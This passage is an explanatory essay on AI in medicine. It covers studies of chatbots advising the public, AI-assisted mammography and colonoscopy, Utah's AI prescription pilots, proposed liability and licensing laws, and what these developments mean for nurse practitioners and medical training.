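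Patients have even more trouble. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical situations written by three doctors, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

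The researchers also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. People without a chatbot did better, naming one a little under half the time, according to a rough calculation from the published odds. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3 percent of the time, and people chose it about 43 percent of the time with or without a chatbot.

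The transcripts show where the knowledge got lost:

| Out of 100 cases | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| AI alone reads the full scenario | 95 |
| AI talks to a person and mentions the condition | about 69 |
| The person then names it in their answer | fewer than 35 |

Part of the loss happened because people left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the person never added any more. The rest happened because the chatbots typically offered two or more possible conditions, only about a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing among them. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

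Novices with AI beat trained biologists on virology questions, but they could paste in complete questions that an expert had written. A patient, by contrast, has to work out which facts matter, and doctors spend years learning to ask for them.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 from participants who were paid £2.25 to act as patients. Real patients know their own bodies and have more reason to be careful, though they may also be frightened. Newer models ask more follow-up questions, which should help with the missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether patients will get better results from them.

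AI can learn to interview people. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, actors playing patients typed messages either to AMIE, Google's AI system for medical conversations, or to one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE diagnosed the 159 cases more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the doctors weren't used to seeing patients by text, and actors who have learned a case are easier to interview than the public. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI systems acting as patients, the results improved but barely predicted which cases real people would get wrong. AMIE's results with actors are encouraging, but they don't show how well such a system would do with the public.

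### Reading scans and finding growths

The best evidence on practised skill comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. The AI, an image-recognition program rather than a chatbot, marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

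In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Doctors diagnosed the rest before the next screening. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. The gain was larger for women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are hard to read. Screening found 71.1 percent of their cancers with AI and 60 percent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

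The jump from 73.8 to 80.5 percent sounds as if AI caught cancers that would otherwise have turned up a few months later. Mostly it didn't. HealthDay (2026) gives the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

| Per 100,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 640 | about 500 |
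| Cancers found between screenings | 155 | 176 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |

Screening with AI found about 140 more cancers, but only 21 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would not have become apparent before the next screening. Some of these will be dangerous, and doctors can now treat them early, but others might never have caused harm. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most scans, but it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

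A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so the AI replaced only a second expert opinion. Hospitals could respond by employing fewer radiologists or by screening more women.

Doctors who use AI every day may also lose some skill. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, but continued to do some procedures without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) compared the procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The margin of error for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

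These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had an established skill to lose. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspects that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

The Polish study can't prove that using AI made doctors worse at finding growths without it. Patients weren't randomly assigned to AI, so those examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. The centres also did far more colonoscopies after AI was introduced, about 1,380 compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Three months is a short period, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a study by Okumura and colleagues points the other way. The Polish result is a good reason to run a randomised trial but a weak reason to avoid AI, because AI raises detection while it is in use. To weigh that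 gain against a possible loss of skill, a hospital would need to know how often its doctors will work without AI.

Whatever the results of such trials, unaided skill matters more in medicine than in most trades. When the American residents lost power in Uganda, they could not wait until the AI was available again.

### What Utah has allowed

In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's AI policy office can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the partnership as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions.

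A patient identifies herself on the company's website and answers questions about her medicines, side effects and history. If nothing looks wrong, the AI renews her prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it passes her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. Nearly 200 common medicines qualify, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

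The AI was supposed to gain independence in three phases. A doctor first approves every renewal, then reviews each one soon after it goes out, and finally checks a random sample. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused, largely on the grounds that doctors were still approving every renewal. Doctors were still doing so in November, ten months after the announcement, as Tanner reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), so the AI had not yet renewed any prescriptions on its own authority.

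The evidence so far is thin. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the company rated the chatbot's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But outside testers had found ways that a hostile user might exploit the system, and the state had no solid evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A pharmacist in Drug Topics (2026) objects that anyone who renews a blood pressure drug ought to know the patient's blood pressure, which a pharmacist can measure but the chatbot can't.

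In October Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. The AI chooses among treatments that doctors have approved in advance, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It prescribes only creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

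Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. Reviewing a few hundred cases will catch common errors but can miss rare ones. If a doctor checks 100 prescriptions and finds none that are dangerous, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, it could still be 0.6 percent. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because they seldom do serious harm, but the same number of clean cases would be weak evidence that the AI can prescribe blood thinners safely.

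Neither pilot lets an outsider practise medicine. Utah made its acne agreement with Magic Health and a subsidiary, which trade together as Nolla. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) limits the exemption to 12 months and to the service in the company's proposal. Even a talented amateur in Utah who uses a chatbot to treat a neighbour's acne with prescription cream is still breaking the law. Patients and the company's owners have gained, and doctors still wrote the treatment options and check the results.

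### Who answers for a mistake?

A medical licence gives patients someone to hold responsible. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient can sue, and the licensing board can end the doctor's career. An AI can't pay damages or lose a career, so lawmakers who want it to treat people have to find another way to hold someone responsible for its mistakes.

Under Utah's acne agreement, the company, Nolla, takes the doctor's place and cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. In November, the state published a draft law that would go further. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft separates AI that advises a clinician, AI that acts first under a written protocol, and AI that treats patients without meaningful review. Meaningful review means that a licensed clinician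 evaluates each output for the specific patient before it takes effect. The company would be responsible as a provider and have no protection from malpractice claims.

Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a permanent licence, to be held by "a corporate or legal entity". A company would need as much malpractice insurance as a human specialist in the same field, a bond of at least $50,000 and, if its AI acts on patients, a licensed physician as medical director. To work without supervision, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. It could prescribe anything within its approved scope except controlled drugs.

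The bill also favoured companies. If the board failed to decide within 90 days, the company would usually get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements. While a licence was provisional, the law would cap what patients could recover for pain and suffering, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. The medical director would not be liable for the AI's mistakes.

The bill would not have given self-taught people a new way to practice medicine. Under its terms, a company's authority "does not confer practice authority on any unlicensed individual" who builds or runs the AI. An entrepreneur without a medical degree could have owned the service, but such entrepreneurs can already own chains of clinics.

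The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote the model for the Iowa bill. Its lobbyist, the only person to speak in favour of the bill at a hearing covered by Iowa Public Radio (2026), said autonomous AI could help places with too few doctors. A similar bill in Idaho also failed, and the institute published a new version in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

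The American Medical Association has adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. Some states have also passed laws that reserve licences for humans, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July.

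States license doctors, but they can't decide alone whether AI may practise medicine, because the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, and that its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also raises the question of FDA permission for Nolla, because a state sandbox can suspend only state law. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, would count AI as a licensed prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it.

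### How nurses won the right to prescribe

Nurse practitioners, Autor's model for how expert work spreads, took decades to take on work done by doctors. The University of Colorado started the first training programme in 1965. Current American standards require at least 750 hours of supervised practice with patients, on top of the degrees, while a doctor finishing residency has well over 10,000. State legislatures had to change the law one at a time, and after 60 years only a little over half let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's involvement.

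Doctors seem to lose some of the pay that comes from licensing when the law lets nurse practitioners compete with them. The 2016 study by Kleiner and three colleagues, which found higher prices under strict rules, also found that doctors earned more and worked longer hours in states where only they could prescribe controlled drugs. Nurse practitioners earned less in those states.

Whether patients do worse with a nurse practitioner than with a doctor depends on the kind of care. Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 patients to one or the other for ordinary primary care, and reported in 2000 that the two groups were equally healthy six months later. In the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer and had more avoidable hospital admissions. But individual clinicians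 varied so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

AI could help people who have some clinical training but not a medical degree. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where many patients see clinical officers, who train for about four years. In 2025 the company and OpenAI reported on nearly 40,000 visits. In some of them, a GPT-4o assistant checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment when clinicians had the assistant. Patients didn't clearly recover better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Still, unlike Bean's participants, the clinicians could examine the patient, knew which facts to record and could judge a warning. This fits Autor's prediction that AI would help people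 who already have foundational training.

AI therefore looks like a more serious threat to the medical degree when used by clinicians with shorter training than when used by people with no credential. A nurse practitioner can qualify in about half the time a doctor needs. If AI closes much of the gap in diagnosis between the two, legislators will find it harder to justify requiring nurse practitioners to get a doctor's signature.

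### Who is training to be a doctor?

Students were still interested in medicine when the newest classes applied. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted about 54,700 applicants for places starting in 2025, about 5 percent more than a year earlier and the first rise in four years. Total enrolment passed 100,000 for the first time. Most of these applicants applied in 2024, before Tarifi's interview and Utah's pilots, so the figures don't reflect how students see medicine now.

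After medical school, the number of residency posts limits how many doctors the United States can produce. Hospitals offered a record of about 43,200 posts in the 2025 national match. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays for much of this training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of posts Medicare supports. The public money partly protects medicine from the problem that junior lawyers and programmers face, and the cap supports doctors' pay by keeping them scarce, whatever AI can do.

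AI was expected to hurt radiology before other medical specialties. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or so. In a survey of American medical students that Kristen Reeder and Hwan Lee published in 2022, AI had deterred about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice.

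Students who ignored Hinton did well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training posts that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, up 48 percent since 2015, and a record share of jobs was unfilled. One reason is that radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time reading images, according to a 2012 study that Mousa cites. If AI cut all reading by 44 percent, as it did in the Swedish trial, it would free only about 16 percent of their working day. Hospitals have also been ordering more scans every year. Hinton was wrong about the jobs but much less wrong about what AI would be able to do, and today's students will practise into the 2060s, so AI could still reduce demand for radiologists during their careers.

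More medical schools are teaching their students about AI. In a 2024 survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges, 77 percent of 182 American and Canadian schools covered it, up from 53 percent a year before. The Icahn School of Medicine in New York has given all its students access to ChatGPT. Lessons about AI are easier to add than exams that test what AI can't do. From 2004, American medical students had to pass a national exam in which they interviewed and examined actors playing patients, but the examiners dropped it permanently in 2021. Schools still run their own versions, but the remaining national exams consist largely of written questions, the part of medicine AI does best.

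A medical degree would remain a good investment even if doctors' pay fell a lot. Suppose a student pays $240,000 in tuition, gives up four years of work at the median bachelor's salary of about $82,000, and then earns $70,000 a year during a four-year residency. She finishes about $620,000 behind a typical worker with a bachelor's degree. At the median physician's pay of about $276,000, she catches up in a little over three years. If AI cut that pay by a third, it would take six years, and if AI halved it, eleven. This estimate leaves out taxes and interest, and it is as rough as the one for the PhD, which came to nearly seven years at today's salaries. Doctors' pay would have to fall by more than a third before a medical degree took as long to pay off as a PhD does now.
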